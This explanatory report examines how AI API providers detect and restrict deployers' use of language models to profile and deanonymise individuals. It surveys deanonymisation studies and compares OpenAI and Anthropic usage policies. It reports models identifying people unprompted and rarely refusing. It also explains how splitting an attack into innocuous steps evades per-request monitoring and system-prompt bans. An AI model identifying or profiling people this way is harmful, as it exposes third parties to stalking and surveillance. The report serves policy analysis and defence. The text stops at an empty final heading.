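# How AI API providers detect and police the profiling of individuals by small deployers

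## What does profiling people through a model API involve?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers written requests with text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The company that runs the model is the provider. A customer who builds a product or workflow on the model is a deployer, and the person who uses the product is the end user. Some deployers are large businesses with negotiated contracts. A small deployer is a lone developer, a contractor or a small firm that typically gets access through self-service sign-up.

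A product built to find things out about people involves the person profiled as well as the provider, the deployer and the end user. The deployer has accepted the provider's terms, and the end user has usually accepted the deployer's, but the person profiled has no contract with the other three and may not know they exist. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls someone in this position a "recipient", a person who experiences a system's action without any part in producing it. To protect the recipient, a provider has to restrain the deployer, its own paying customer.

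European law uses "provider" and "deployer" differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as distinguishing between model providers, system providers and deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes the definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market "under its own name or trademark". By that definition, a two-person firm that sells a candidate-screening tool under its own brand is a provider, even though it is a deployer of somebody else's model in the sense used above.

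### Four tasks

Individual profiling means collecting or inferring facts about a particular person to identify, classify, score or monitor them. In practice it involves four tasks, and one product may do several of them.

One form of profiling is inferring attributes such as age, income, home city and health from text, even when the person never stated them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known example, a blog post whose writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and about the price of "34d" in a shop, and remembers watching Twin Peaks after school. A model can infer from these details that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne. A whole posting history provides many more such cues. The program in *GraphProfiler* (2026) inferred attributes correctly 86.7% of the time on a benchmark covering eight of them, and 84.6%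 of the time on a second dataset. It also cited the posts behind its guesses, and deleting those posts reduced its accuracy far more than deleting the same number at random.

Deanonymisation goes further by linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real identity. It can also work in reverse, since a stalker who already knows someone's name may want to find their pseudonymous account.

Scoring or ranking assigns people a number for something such as a job applicant's suitability or a customer's likelihood of fraud. Research on language models has measured this task less directly. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues gathered public facts about 30 volunteers and used them to write job suggestions. In blind comparisons with suggestions written from less information, these won 73% to 93% of the volunteers' votes, depending on the rival method. So the facts are useful to a recruiter,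 but the experiment did not test whether a model can rank applicants fairly or accurately.

Monitoring means repeating the profiling over time. One volunteer in the same study had posted nothing that was sensitive on its own. From posts with dates and locations, the researchers' program worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough wealth bracket, and the volunteer confirmed all three. A deployer who wants to know when the routine changes only has to run the program again the next week.

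### Why the cost fell

Profiling of this kind is not new in principle. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released as anonymous to named profiles on the film site IMDb. But their attack needed structured data, such as film titles, star ratings and dates, and a matching method written for the purpose. Ordinary posts are unstructured, and Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Privacy* that profiling people from such material took too much expertise to be worth doing at scale. Language models can read unstructured text and follow instructions in plain English.

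Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the Netflix attack to see how much specialist work it still required. They gave a model a noisy fragment of one person's ratings and a pool of 1,000 anonymous records, with only general instructions on what to compare, so nobody had to write a matching algorithm. When the fragment held just two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, against 56% to 60% for the hand-built method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did worse than that method, at 53%.

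Profiling people this way also costs little. Chen and colleagues built an agent, a model that can use tools such as web search and decide its own next step, and gave it the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had consented. Human experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent running on GPT-4o took about five minutes and found 70, of which 92% were correct. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it found 96 facts for less than $3, though it took about 21 minutes. The sample was small, and academics leave unusually rich public records, but a second test on 30 volunteers from varied occupations gave similar results. The agent found 68 facts about each volunteer, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

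### How well deanonymisation works

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on naming pseudonymous people. It reports two main kinds of test, and its headline figures do not all come from the same kind.

In the first, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose forum biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their true identities were known. They had a model summarise each user's posts and remove names, handles and other direct identifiers, then gave the summary to an agent with web search and asked it to identify the person. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, and declined to guess in nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

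Precision is the share of the names given that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of the findable people that the system found, here 226 of 338, or 67%. An operator can usually trade one for the other. If the system gives only names that are very likely to be right, it makes fewer mistakes but finds fewer people.

The second kind of test dropped the open web in order to measure that trade-off. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They describe four stages:

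- Extract: a model condenses each person's text into a summary of identifying traits.
- Search: software compares the summaries by meaning and draws up a shortlist of similar accounts.
- Reason: a model picks the likeliest account on the shortlist, or none, and a stronger model checks the pair.
- Calibrate: a confidence score decides whether the system answers at all.

At a threshold where 99% of answers were correct, the full system found 45.1% of the people, the search stage alone found 4.4%, and an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Most of the gain at this threshold therefore came from having models read and weigh the candidates. The researchers did not release their code or the agent's prompts.

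These numbers may not fully carry over to ordinary people. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Somebody who links a forum account to LinkedIn was not hiding, and probably wrote more freely as a result. They therefore expect recall to be lower in real use, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, since a well-calibrated system should not guess more rashly about strangers. That is plausible, but they could not test it on people who really were hiding.

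There is a further difficulty, which matters more to the person wrongly named. In the LinkedIn test every person searched for did have an account in the pool. A real operator cannot count on that. Lermen and colleagues give the formula for what happens when some people have no match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here π is the share of searched people who have a match in the pool, T is how often the system finds that match, W is how often it picks a wrong account when a right one exists, and F is how often it names somebody when no right account exists. With invented but reasonable values of 45% for T, 0.5% for W and 1% for F, precision is 99% if everybody has a match. If only one person in a hundred does, precision falls to 31%, so about two names in three are wrong. A careful operator can compensate by raising the confidence threshold for naming someone.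 In a separate test on Reddit accounts, the method was estimated to hold 90% precision and still find about 9% of the people who had a match, even when only one search in 10,000 had one. A small deployer who has never measured F would not know that the threshold needed raising.

Newer work mostly extends these figures. In *AgentDoxx*, published in October, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people and asked 15 model set-ups, most of them with web search, to name the person behind each. The best five succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. For six set-ups, keeping only the answers that the model marked as highly confident raised precision to between 89% and 97%, so even an unskilled operator could use the model's stated confidence as a rough filter. Models also improved quickly. On a subset of 143 interviews that at least one set-up had identified correctly,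 GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named the person in 42% and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, in 95%.

Wen and Li caution against reading these results as the risk to the general population, since everyone in the set had disclosed their identity online. They found a far lower rate when they tested real material, a set of 1,250 redacted interviews that Anthropic had released with professionals about their use of AI. Repeated runs produced a stable match for 43 of them, or 3.4%. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, had earlier counted 53 matches in the same collection. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so both counts cover only matches that survived checking and could be too high or too low.

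A few per cent is probably the better estimate of how often someone can be identified from one redacted conversation. People are easier to identify from a long-lived account. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users whose two sets of posts had one film in common, and 48% for those with ten or more. Occupation also matters. In Wen and Li's tests, professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, presumably because a professor's publications are indexed under one name while an actor shares credits with a cast.

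### Refusals, and what the researchers expect of monitoring

Models usually don't refuse these requests. Li and colleagues saw no refusals in their tests. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with customer identities and one anonymous, and asked them outright to find the person who appeared in both. Each condition had 20 cases. Claude 4.5 refused at most two (10%) in any condition, and GPT-5 at most five (25%). GPT-5 refused most often when the request named a target and the data consisted of places and times. Ko and colleagues suspect this is because such requests resemble tracking.

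Claude 4.5 identified the person in 70% to 80% of cases even when the user asked only an ordinary business question and showed no interest in anyone's identity. A deployer can therefore build a profiling product unintentionally.

Explicit instructions not to identify people help in some conditions. When Wen and Li added one to the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request), average success fell from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Chen and colleagues tried a similar instruction against their own agent, and it blocked almost nothing. The results probably differ because Wen and Li asked for the identity directly, whereas Chen and colleagues' agent broke the job into small procedural steps, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page. The deployer normally writes the system prompt,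 and a deployer who wants the names will leave such an instruction out.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that providers could watch for deanonymisation attempts, but they are pessimistic about it for the same reason. Their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, and each of those requests looks harmless. They infer this difficulty from the design of the attack and did not test any provider's monitoring. A provider that examines an account's traffic as a whole has more evidence than one that judges each request alone. Monitoring also covers only models that a provider runs. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to see how they are used.

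### The same tasks in lawful work

Providers can't simply block all four tasks, because much legitimate work depends on them. Banks check whether a new applicant has defaulted under another name. Recruiters read public profiles and rank candidates, and Chen and colleagues list automated screening by headhunting firms among the likely uses of tools like theirs. Market researchers infer age and income from what customers write. A reporter may try to find out who runs an anonymous account that spreads false claims about a hospital. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveys how government analysts, police and private security firms use the same techniques, and finds that the techniques have substantial practical value.

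Blunt restrictions can also make models worse at legitimate work, some much more than others. When Ko and colleagues told Claude 4.5 never to link records across the two tables, it almost stopped identifying named targets, but its success at the legitimate part of those tasks also fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's success fell by only five percentage points.

One of their test requests shows how little the wording may reveal about the user's purpose. The user says that a certain customer may be posting anonymous reviews to push up a product's rating, and asks the model to find that customer in the anonymous records. A retailer investigating fake reviews would write this, and a retailer trying to unmask a critic might write the same thing with one or two words changed. The two cases differ in who is asking, by what right, and what will happen to the person once named, but the request need not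 include any of these facts.

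## Which kinds of profiling do providers forbid?

A provider's usage policy is a published list of forbidden and restricted uses, which customers accept along with the terms of service. Each provider writes its own list, so Google or Mistral may allow a use that OpenAI or Anthropic bans. Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November.

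OpenAI and Anthropic each ban only certain kinds of individual profiling. OpenAI's broadest rule depends mainly on what kind of information the customer handles, while Anthropic's rules depend more on whether the person being profiled agreed and what the customer intends to do.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a profile of someone | Forbids it for private or sensitive information, unless the person authorises it | Forbids it when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person |
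| Tracking someone | Applies the same rule as for compiling a profile | Forbids it without the person's consent, even from stored data |
| Naming a pseudonymous writer | Has no specific rule, though the privacy rule probably applies | Forbids it when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person |
| Scoring people on social behaviour | Forbids it outright | Forbids it without notice or consent |
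| Inferring sensitive attributes | Forbids it outright | Forbids inferring several of them from biometric data |
| Inferring emotions | Forbids it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Forbids it everywhere, with the same exceptions |
| Ranking job applicants | Requires human review of high-stakes actions | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure to the applicant |
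| Journalism | Has no specific exception | Exempts it from the surveillance rules, on a condition |

Both companies treat governments separately. OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses that it hasn't reviewed and approved, and Anthropic may sign contracts that adjust its restrictions to fit a government customer's legal powers.

### OpenAI's two privacy rules

OpenAI has a general privacy rule and a list of uses it says it never allows. The general rule forbids customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". Only the people described can give that authorisation, not the deployer or the end user. The rule covers most of what a profiling product does, from collecting facts in several places to passing the result to a client.

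The policy does not define "private or sensitive". A medical record is clearly private and a published job history clearly isn't, but much of what a language model can infer about someone lies in between, such as the weekly commute that Chen and colleagues' program pieced together from one volunteer's posts. A deployer who used only public posts broke no rule if "private" describes the source, but did profile private information if it describes the result. The second reading seems better, because OpenAI presents the four verbs as examples of attempts to compromise people's privacy, and a list of someone's movements does that wherever the information came from. But a developer could in good faith read the sentence the other way.

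OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes evaluating or classifying individuals "based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", with social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes as examples. This rule has no exception for consent, although other rules on the list have exceptions. For example, customers may build a facial recognition database if the people in it consent, and may infer emotions at work for medical or safety reasons. This suggests that OpenAI left consent out of the classification rule on purpose, in which case an agreement that satisfies the general privacy rule would not permit this kind of classification.

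Taken literally, the classification rule would ban a bank from rating an applicant as reliable and a quiz from telling players their personality type, because both classify people by a trait. OpenAI almost certainly doesn't intend to ban all such uses. The same policy forbids automating high-stakes actions in employment, credit and insurance "without human review", which implies that customers may use its models for these decisions if a person checks them, and such decisions are hard to make without evaluating people. The policy contains no test for distinguishing permitted evaluations from forbidden ones, so deployers have to guess and OpenAI has wide discretion.

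An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which the software company Databricks reproduces in its documentation, has the same privacy rule and ban on classification as the November revision. The earlier version required approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the revision also requires it for law enforcement.

A larger change, especially for small deployers, came in 2022. OpenAI used to ask developers to register their applications and submit them for review. According to the policy's changelog, in October 2022 it stopped making them wait for approval, and the next month it dropped registration, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Since then, small deployers have generally had to judge for themselves whether their products comply with the policy, without first describing them to OpenAI.

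### Consent and purpose in Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* places most of the relevant rules in a section on surveillance and a few in one on privacy. Five clauses matter most for products that profile people:

- **Tracking:** customers may not target or track a person without consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations. The clause covers live monitoring and the analysis of data collected earlier.
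- **Unmasking and dossiers:** customers may not identify people from pseudonymous activity, or compile dossiers on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target".
- **Selling profiles:** customers may not combine personal data from several sources into profiles for third parties without the awareness and agreement of the people profiled, if this furthers some other use that the policy forbids.
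- **Scoring:** customers may not rate people on trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent".
- **Tools:** customers may not build or improve surveillance capabilities for the uses that the section prohibits.

The tracking clause forbids monitoring people's online activities without their consent, whatever the motive. The unmasking clause depends on the purpose of the identification, so it allows some that the person never agreed to. For example, a publisher might want to offer an anonymous blogger a book contract. Finding out the blogger's name once for that purpose does not seem to break the unmasking clause. But having the model check every week what the blogger posts under other accounts, without the blogger's consent, would break the tracking clause.

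Anthropic's tracking clause applies even to public posts. This makes it stricter than OpenAI's general rule, which may not cover public material at all. The clause is also very broad. For example, a fan who has a model summarise a musician's public posts every Friday is monitoring a person's online activities, probably without permission. Presumably Anthropic would say that the words "target or track" exclude the fan, but the policy does not explain how.

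Because of its last condition, the clause on selling profiles applies only when the profiles serve something the policy bans elsewhere. Otherwise, a data broker may compile profiles from many sources without telling anyone and not break this clause. The clause therefore mainly extends responsibility to the supplier, so a firm that sells dossiers to a stalker is responsible even though its client did the stalking.

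Anthropic is more permissive than OpenAI on scoring. Its phrase "notification or their consent" most naturally means that either is enough, so a company that tells people it is rating them may go ahead even if they object. OpenAI forbids the same rating even when people consent to it.

The clause on tools also covers customers who never send Anthropic anything about a real person. A developer might use Claude only to write the code for a tracking product and then run it on an open-weight model. That would still break the rule, although Anthropic's only evidence would be the coding requests.

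Anthropic lists several activities that the surveillance section does not prohibit, including content moderation, journalism, authorised security research, aggregated or anonymised analysis, and analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. These exceptions apply only if nobody uses the activities for purposes the section prohibits.

Consent is a demanding standard in some ordinary settings, such as employment. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, Cornelißen (2026) advises that a feature analysing individual employees' messages now needs a sound basis in consent or law that the company can also show to the model provider. Anthropic's tracking clause mentions only consent, so an employer who relies on another legal ground would satisfy Cornelißen's advice but could still breach the clause as written.

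Anthropic also publishes examples for agents that do not quite match its policy. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page that predates the November revision, forbids using agents to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent". That suggests notice would be enough, whereas the policy requires consent. The page is stricter than the policy in forbidding profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", with no condition about purpose or consent. Personal circumstances could include somebody's job, debts or marriage, which would cover most useful profiles. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which introduced the page, describes the examples as supplementary and not meant to supersede the policy. A deployer who finds a conflict should therefore follow the policy, though ignoring the stricter example would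 be unwise.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic's rules have not simply become stricter over time. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade businesses to gather information on an individual in order to "track, target or report on their identity", which was broad enough to cover almost any people-search service. The policy also banned social scoring and automated decisions about whether someone is employable.

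The next year, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced much of this. It no longer mentioned gathering information to report on someone's identity. It forbade tracking a person's physical location, emotional state or communication without consent, and kept the flat ban on social scoring. It moved CV screening and hiring tools to a list of high-risk uses, which it allowed if a qualified professional reviewed the results and the customer disclosed the use of AI. The tracking wording was still in use in September 2025, when Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted it and described how the policy had frustrated US law enforcement agencies.

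The November 2026 version extends the tracking clause to online activities, movements and associations, and adds the reference to data collected earlier. It also mentions deanonymisation, which the 2024 policy did not. It loosens the rule on scoring, which the 2024 policy banned outright, by allowing it with notice or consent.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules, and says they draw on patterns of misuse, including surveillance, that the company observed over the past year. Anthropic may well have already been enforcing the rules as they are now worded. But a customer who analysed an archive of somebody's old posts could previously have argued that "track" meant following a person in the present, and the new wording rules out that argument. Cornelißen points out that clients and in-house lawyers can now cite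 the explicit wording against a product team.

Anthropic also lowered the threshold for acting against a customer. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the September 2025 policy provided for sanctions if Anthropic learned that a customer had violated it, whereas the new policy requires only a suspicion that the customer may have. This matters for rules that depend on purpose, because Anthropic will seldom be able to establish why somebody wanted a name but may often have grounds for suspicion.

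### Who answers for the end user

The person looking up a name is often an end user rather than the deployer. OpenAI's *Business terms* require customers not to break its policies or "permit End Users" to break them. Anthropic applies its policy directly to everyone who submits inputs, including the end users of products that integrate Claude. The policy also applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller.

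The two approaches probably have the same result in practice. An end user usually has no account with the provider, so the provider can restrict only the deployer's account. A deployer whose users identify strangers can therefore lose access even if its own employees never ran a search.

It is less clear how much a deployer must do to avoid "permitting" misuse. A firm that advertises a tool for finding out who runs an anonymous account has obviously permitted misuse. A harder case is a firm that sells a general research assistant and forbids stalking in its terms, but never checks what users do. It has not given permission in the ordinary sense, but it has made the misuse possible.

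Responsibility is more explicit for agents. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers, tools and connected systems. Ko and colleagues found that a model may identify someone while carrying out a request, even when nobody asked it to, and the deployer is still responsible when that happens.

OpenAI also requires prior review and approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. This requirement does not cover applications that only use a model to power their features. Most profiling products would fall into the second group, because their customers buy reports or scores rather than direct access to the model.

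### How EU law reaches customers through the terms

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits a short list of AI practices. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* summarises them for customers in eight points. Two concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The other six all involve judging or identifying individuals:

- social scoring that leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment
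- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some lawfully acquired data
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

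OpenAI says it expects customers in the EU, including individual developers, to comply with the Act, and tells them not to use its services for any of these practices. Its business terms separately forbid any use that breaks applicable law. A developer who violates Article 5 therefore also breaches their contract with OpenAI, which can act without waiting for a regulator.

OpenAI's usage policies are broader than the EU AI Act in two ways. First, they also apply outside the EU, so a developer in Brazil with only Brazilian customers accepts several restrictions that closely resemble European law. Second, some of the restrictions themselves are broader, most clearly the one on social scoring. As OpenAI summarises Article 5 of the Act, a social score is unlawful only if it leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the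 person's behaviour. A landlord who rejects tenants because of how they argue about football online might be breaking that rule, though this would be open to dispute. OpenAI's usage policies forbid the classification regardless of how the landlord uses it.

Anthropic's policy also borrows from Article 5. It forbids using biometric data to work out someone's race, politics, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. OpenAI's summary of Article 5 lists the same characteristics in the same order, and Anthropic's policy already included them in June 2024. The policy leaves out the exception for lawfully acquired data.

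Article 5 adds much less for products that work from ordinary text. Its list of prohibited practices doesn't include identifying the owner of a pseudonymous account or compiling a background report from public posts. Other laws may restrict both, but the relevant part of the provider's terms is its own privacy rules. OpenAI also leaves the legal assessment to its customers. It tells them that its summary is not legal advice and that the European Commission's guidance on prohibited practices may help them work out their own obligations. A large company can ask its lawyers to do that, but a lone developer probably has to interpret the guidance without legal help.

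### Four borderline products

#### A dating-safety lookup

Suppose an app lets people check on somebody they have arranged to meet. The user enters a name and perhaps a photograph, and the app searches the web and writes a report. Some versions of this app clearly break the rules. OpenAI forbids including a trust score in the report, and Anthropic forbids it unless the person being checked is notified or consents, so the check could not be secret. Another version matches the photograph against faces online. Anthropic lists facial recognition among its examples of tracking without consent, and OpenAI would require consent from everyone in the database of faces.

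Predicting that the match will turn violent is also risky, because OpenAI forbids assessing the likelihood of a crime solely from someone's traits or from profiling. Reporting a conviction for assault is different because it involves no prediction.

It is hard to tell whether providers forbid a plain summary of public information. Anthropic's rules on dossiers depend on purpose, and checking for a history of violence before a first date is not an attempt to harm anyone. Whether a single search counts as "monitoring" someone's online activities is less clear. That rule also covers information collected earlier, so the app's developer can't be confident that the search is allowed. Under OpenAI's rule, the match hasn't authorised anything, so the answer depends on whether the facts are private or sensitive. A criminal record may be sensitive even if it is public.

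Also, only some of the app's users share its good purpose. An abusive former partner could enter a name and get the same report. The developer could solve much of this problem by requiring both people to agree to the check. That would satisfy Anthropic's consent rules and OpenAI's authorisation rule, but OpenAI would still forbid the trust score.

#### A tool that ranks job candidates

Anthropic lists screening, ranking and rejecting job candidates among its high-risk areas. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it and must have the authority to change it, and the candidate must be told that AI was involved. Some decisions that favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, can go ahead without human review, but hiring is not among them. The requirements do not cover internal summaries that are not the final recommendation, so they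 might not apply to a tool that condenses each CV to half a page. They would apply to a tool that sorts the CVs from best to worst.

The rules here changed more than Anthropic's description suggests. Cornelißen reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties are unchanged. But in August 2025 Anthropic said they applied to output that reached consumers and not to dealings between businesses, so a firm selling ranking software to recruiters could have thought it was exempt. The 2026 policy applies them to anyone who uses the model to make such a recommendation.

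OpenAI also requires human review for high-stakes actions in employment, though its usage policies do not require that the candidate be told. The ban on classifying people by personal traits is harder to apply. Ranking applicants by years of experience or by a coding test seems safe, since otherwise the human review rule would cover little in hiring. Ranking them by how agreeable they seem on social media looks like what the ban describes, and human review would not make it permissible. OpenAI's wording does not settle whether a model may score traits that fall between these examples, such as being organised or writing clearly, which employers legitimately care about.

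Anthropic forbids using software to infer from a video interview whether a candidate is nervous or enthusiastic, unless there is a medical or safety reason. OpenAI forbids inferring emotions in the workplace, which presumably includes job interviews, although candidates do not yet work there.

#### A brand-sentiment dashboard

To show a company what people think of its new running shoe, a small firm builds a dashboard that analyses thousands of posts and reports that 62% are favourable. This is the easiest of the four cases. Anthropic expressly permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, and OpenAI's privacy rules concern individuals, so a percentage for a whole market should not break either provider's rules.

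Anthropic forbids techniques that infer the emotions of "a natural person", without limiting the ban to faces or voices. The ban may therefore unexpectedly cover software that labels a post as angry, since the label in a sense infers the emotion of whoever wrote it. The exception for aggregated analysis should protect a dashboard that only adds up the labels, but it less clearly protects one that shows each angry post beside its author's name.

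The larger risk is that the product changes gradually. The client first asks to see the 50 harshest critics, which turns a measurement of opinion into a list of people. The client then asks for an alert whenever one of them posts again, which is monitoring of individuals and which Anthropic forbids without their consent. Finally, the client asks which of them are in the customer database. If the critics use pseudonyms, this is deanonymisation, and whether Anthropic forbids it depends on what the client intends to do with the names. The developer may need only a few lines of code for each step, and could reach the last one without ever deciding to build a surveillance product.

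#### A newspaper's research on an official

Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules, provided that it does not serve the purposes those rules prohibit. The exemption only makes sense if "purposes" means ends such as harassment and intimidation. The rules also prohibit tracking a person's associations without consent, and if that counted as a purpose, the condition would cancel the exemption. Suppose a reporter suspects that a city official has steered contracts to friends, and uses a model to collect the official's public statements, company records and social connections without consent. On this reading, the exemption covers the reporter, because investigating how an official spends public money is neither harassment nor intimidation.

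A more serious gap is that the exemption covers only the surveillance section. Anthropic's privacy section separately forbids collecting or misusing confidential data or non-public contact details without permission, and it has no exception for journalism. A reporter working from published accounts is unlikely to breach it, but one who has received leaked contracts, or who needs the official's private telephone number to ask for comment, may do so.

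Anthropic did relax another rule that affects newspapers. Rijo reports that the previous policy treated automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use that required human review and disclosure, and that the new one does not. This makes it easier for a newspaper to publish what it has written with a model's help, but it doesn't change how the reporter may investigate somebody.

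OpenAI's usage policies have no exception for journalism. A reporter profiling an official therefore has to argue that the official's public acts are not private or sensitive information. That argument is sound for contracts and votes but weaker for friendships, debts or a spouse's business. OpenAI can grant exceptions to partners case by case, possibly with written terms. A national newspaper might negotiate one, but a freelance reporter with a self-service account would find that harder.

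Neither policy defines "journalist", so under Anthropic's rules a rival candidate's researcher could start a newsletter, run the same searches on the same official, and claim the same exemption.

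## What can a provider see of its customers' API traffic?

Many of the rules described so far depend on consent or purpose, and a provider has to apply them using only the data it receives. When a deployer connects directly, the provider receives every prompt in full and generates every answer, but it rarely learns why the deployer wanted the answer or who the end user is.

A provider can hold evidence of a violation that none of its employees has read. Anthropic, for example, checks traffic with both human review and classifiers, which are models that label traffic as likely or unlikely to break a rule.

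### What one request contains

The dating-safety app's server sends a request to a model whenever a user looks somebody up. Two developer references, OpenAI's *Create a model response* and Anthropic's *Create a Message*, list the fields such a request can contain.

A secret key or similar credential ties the request to the deployer's account. A self-service account may hold little more than an email address and payment details, though some customers have to supply more. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity and business checks the company is introducing for a few uses. Even a thorough check of the account holder would identify only who runs the dating app, not who is using it to look somebody up.

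The provider also receives the network address that each request came from. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers of one restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, must register approved addresses before they send requests. For most products, though, the address doesn't reveal where the end user is, because it belongs to the deployer's server, which is often a rented machine in a data centre.

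The system prompt is often the most informative field, because deployers use it to tell the model what the product does. The dating app's system prompt might tell the model to write a safety report on a person the user is about to meet. But a deployer can describe the product dishonestly or send no system prompt.

The answer format is a second clue to the product's purpose. Both companies let a deployer supply a template that answers must follow, so that software can read them. If the template has fields for "home area", "employer" and "former partners", the provider can tell what the app collects even when the system prompt is vague.

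The input contains the text, images or files the model works on, and often earlier messages as well. Anthropic's interface does not carry messages over from one request to the next, so a deployer must resend the history each time to continue a conversation. A single request can hold up to 100,000 messages. With OpenAI, deployers can either resend the history or refer to an earlier response or a stored conversation.

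How much the provider learns from the model's use of tools depends on who runs the tools. If the dating app uses the provider's own web search, the provider can see which searches the model ran on the person's name. If the app runs its own search, the provider sees only the model's search request and whatever results the app sends back. The deployer also has to name and usually describe its own tools, so a tool called "save to file on this person" would suggest that the app keeps its reports.

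Finally, the provider can see the model's output, when it was produced and how much text was processed. OpenAI records when each response began and finished, and counts billable web searches. Timing is less useful when a deployer sends requests in bulk. Anthropic, for example, accepts many requests as one batch, each with a label chosen by the deployer, and may take up to 24 hours to process them.

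### End-user identifiers

Both companies offer deployers a way to tell end users apart without naming them. OpenAI's `safety_identifier` field holds a code of up to 128 characters that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which means using a function to turn it into a scrambled code. For visitors who haven't logged in, deployers can send a session ID instead.

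Anthropic's equivalent is `user_id`, inside the `metadata` field. It can hold up to 512 characters, and Anthropic tells deployers not to put names, email addresses or phone numbers in it. Anthropic says it may use the ID to help detect abuse.

Suppose one user of the dating app searches for the same woman 40 times in a month. The provider sees 40 requests mixed in with other users' requests, and it needs user identifiers to tell that one person made them all. Forty searches by one person look much more like stalking than single searches by 40 people, each checking on a date.

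Neither company requires the code. OpenAI recommends it for products where individuals interact with a model, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves the choice to the deployer. The main incentive to send it is that the provider can then act against one user instead of the whole product. In cybersecurity cases, OpenAI may suspend an entire organisation's access to the relevant models if the organisation doesn't send the code, but may suspend only the user concerned if it does.

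OpenAI can also block an identifier from its models entirely, and says it cannot currently reverse such a block. But it describes these blocks as a response to risky biological or chemical activity. It presents the identifier more generally as a way to find users who break its policies, so it could presumably use one to trace a stalker. It's less clear whether OpenAI would block only the stalker or act against the dating app.

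The code has three weaknesses as evidence about profiling. One is that it distinguishes users without identifying them, so the provider would have to ask the deployer who made the 40 searches. OpenAI advises deployers to make users log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Anthropic advises deployers to store an ID with each request so that they can find a specific violation later. A small deployer that does neither may be unable to tell the provider who made the searches.

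The deployer also controls the code, so a dishonest one could give every user the same code or invent a new one for each request. Honest deployers can lose the connection by accident, because OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over from one of its interfaces to another unless the deployer resends them. A blocked user can also open a second account with the app, and OpenAI leaves it to the deployer to prevent this.

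The code is also useless when the deployer is doing the profiling. A contractor who compiles a watchlist for a client may be the only user of the software. All the requests then come from one person using one account, so there are no separate users for the code to distinguish.

Anthropic is testing a more detailed system. A deployer can use Anthropic's *Create User Profile* to register a profile for an end user, or for a company to which it resells access to Claude, and then attach the profile to each request. The profile can include a country, a hashed email address and the date the user signed up with the deployer. That date could help, since 200 searches from an account opened yesterday are more suspicious than 200 from a three-year-old account. But every detail is optional, and Anthropic does not verify what deployers enter, according to its *User Profiles*.

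### What a request does not show

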